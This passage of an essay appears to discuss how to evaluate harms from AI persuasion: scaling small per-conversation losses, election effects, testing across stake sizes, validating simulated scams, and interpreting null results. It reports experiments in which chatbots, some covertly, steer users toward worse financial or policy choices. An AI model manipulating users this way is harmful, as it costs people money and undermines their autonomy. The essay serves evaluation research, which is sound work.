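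An evaluator therefore can't multiply the effect of one session by the number of sessions. But influence might still accumulate, because most users in the experiment heard the chatbot's case only a few times, if at all. A criminal who spends weeks courting someone, by contrast, pursues one aim every day, and a companion chatbot could do the same. The experiment also measured opinions on a policy, so it can't show whether losses accumulate.

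### Adding up small losses

Small effects can still matter if an AI reaches many people. The total depends on how many of them have the relevant conversation:

total loss = number of users × share who have the conversation × average loss per conversation

The AI in the bond experiment cost people 18p each on average. If 100 million people used it and a tenth of them discussed bonds with it once, they would lose £1.8 million between them. Overestimating the average loss by a penny would add £100,000 to that total. The share of users who have the conversation is at least as important, but a one-session experiment can't measure it because researchers have every participant take part in the conversation. Companies can measure it from their own records. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections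 or voting, and only about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

Ten million people who lose 18p each and six people who lose £300,000 each both lose £1.8 million in total, but few would call the two harms equal. Economists often assume that each halving of a person's wealth hurts equally. On that assumption, if everyone starts with £310,000, the six large losses do about three and a half times as much damage as the ten million small ones. This may understate the difference, because someone who loses nearly everything may also lose her home or her marriage, while a loss of 18p has no such effects.

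Adding up participants' monetary losses is even less useful for judging risks of self-harm or risks to elections. The total doesn't measure how likely an AI is to talk someone into suicide. In an election, tiny effects can combine to change the result, though no individual experiences this as a loss. Suppose half of all voters use a chatbot that changes one vote in 100 among its users, always in favour of the same side. That side gains half a point and its opponent loses half a point, which is enough to reverse a result of 50.3% to 49.7%. Velez and colleagues likewise warn that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election.

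### Comparing staged losses with real ones

Researchers can test the assumption about stakes by running the same experiment with bonuses of several sizes and fitting a trend. Suppose an AI moves 30 people in 100 to the worse bond when £1 is at stake, and fewer each time the stake quadruples. The table continues the trend in two ways, with the effect falling at each step by 3 percentage points in one and by a tenth of its previous value in the other.

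| Stake | Falls by 3 points | Falls by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| £1 | 30 | 30 |
| £4 | 27 | 27 |
| £16 | 24 | 24.3 |
| £64 | 21 | 21.9 |
| £16,384 | 9 | 14.3 |
| £1,048,576 | 0 | 10.5 |

Up to £64 the two curves are less than a point apart, and with 1,000 people in each group the measurements would be uncertain by about 4 points either way. We therefore couldn't tell from the experiment which curve is right, although one implies that the AI would persuade nobody to risk a million pounds and the other that it would persuade one person in ten. A fitted trend is fairly reliable within the range of stakes tested and a little beyond it. Researchers can extend that range cheaply by working where money goes further, as Enke and colleagues did in Nairobi. But people in different countries responded differently to the tasks in Akbulut and colleagues' study, so the results may not transfer.

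Researchers can also check whether a harmless substitute predicts real losses. Suppose 1,000 people take part in a simulated scam and 150 fall for it. With the participants' permission, the researchers record who loses money to real criminals over the next three years. If 12 of the 150 do (8%), compared with 17 of the other 850 (2%), then people who fell for the simulation were four times as likely to be defrauded. The true link could be stronger, because those who fell for the simulation may have learned from the debriefing.

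This would validate the simulation as a test of people, but a developer needs a test of AI models. For that, researchers would have to run the simulation with several models and see whether the ones that score highest also do the most harm in actual use. The comparison would be difficult because some models may attract more vulnerable users, such as lonely teenagers, than others.

Observational records can show which kinds of losses to stage. According to FTC testimony, investment scams accounted for about half of the fraud losses that Americans reported to the agency in 2025, with an average loss of over $10,000. That is a good reason to stage losses that involve investment advice. But the records are very incomplete. In one year, people over 60 reported losses of $3 billion to the FTC and, according to HousingWire, $7.75 billion to the FBI. The FTC estimates that their true losses that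 year were between about $13 billion and $120 billion. In a passage quoted by Novak, it says that underreporting "is not well understood", particularly for large losses.

Most of these records also don't show whether an AI did the persuading or what would have happened without it. Reports of individual incidents, like the conversations in which Claude's users regretted sending messages it had written, can show that a kind of harm occurs and what led up to it. Researchers can then recreate that sequence of events in an experiment with a harmless ending.

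### What a positive or null result would justify

The best argument for low-stakes tests is that developers can repeat them with every new model. If participants lose an average of 9p with one model and 18p with its successor on the same task, the developer has good reason to investigate, even if neither figure predicts losses outside the experiment. The comparison requires only that the test's error be about the same for both models.

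Critics can reply that a one-session test may not show which AI is more dangerous. Such a test would rank the openly persuasive AI in the basic-income experiment as about ten times as powerful as the covert one, but people might not keep using a chatbot that lectures them. Velez and colleagues had a model trained to predict users' preferences compare the two AIs' replies to the same messages, and it scored the covert reply higher in 67% of pairs. An AI that persuades less in each conversation could do more harm over a year if people keep talking to it. Even the covert version made users slightly less willing to continue, so a company would have trouble entirely avoiding the trade-off between persuading users and keeping them.

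A positive result is therefore a sound reason for further tests and precautions, but a poor basis for estimating how many people will lose their savings. Null results need even more care. Suppose an AI asks 1,000 participants for their bank details and nobody provides them. A common rule of thumb gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result:

upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ number of participants

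Here the upper limit is 0.3%, which would be 30,000 people if the AI made the same request to ten million. The developer could say that the rate is probably below 0.3% for people like the participants, in one conversation with this model under these instructions. It couldn't apply that limit to the high-risk people it screened out, or to someone who has confided in the AI every night for six months.
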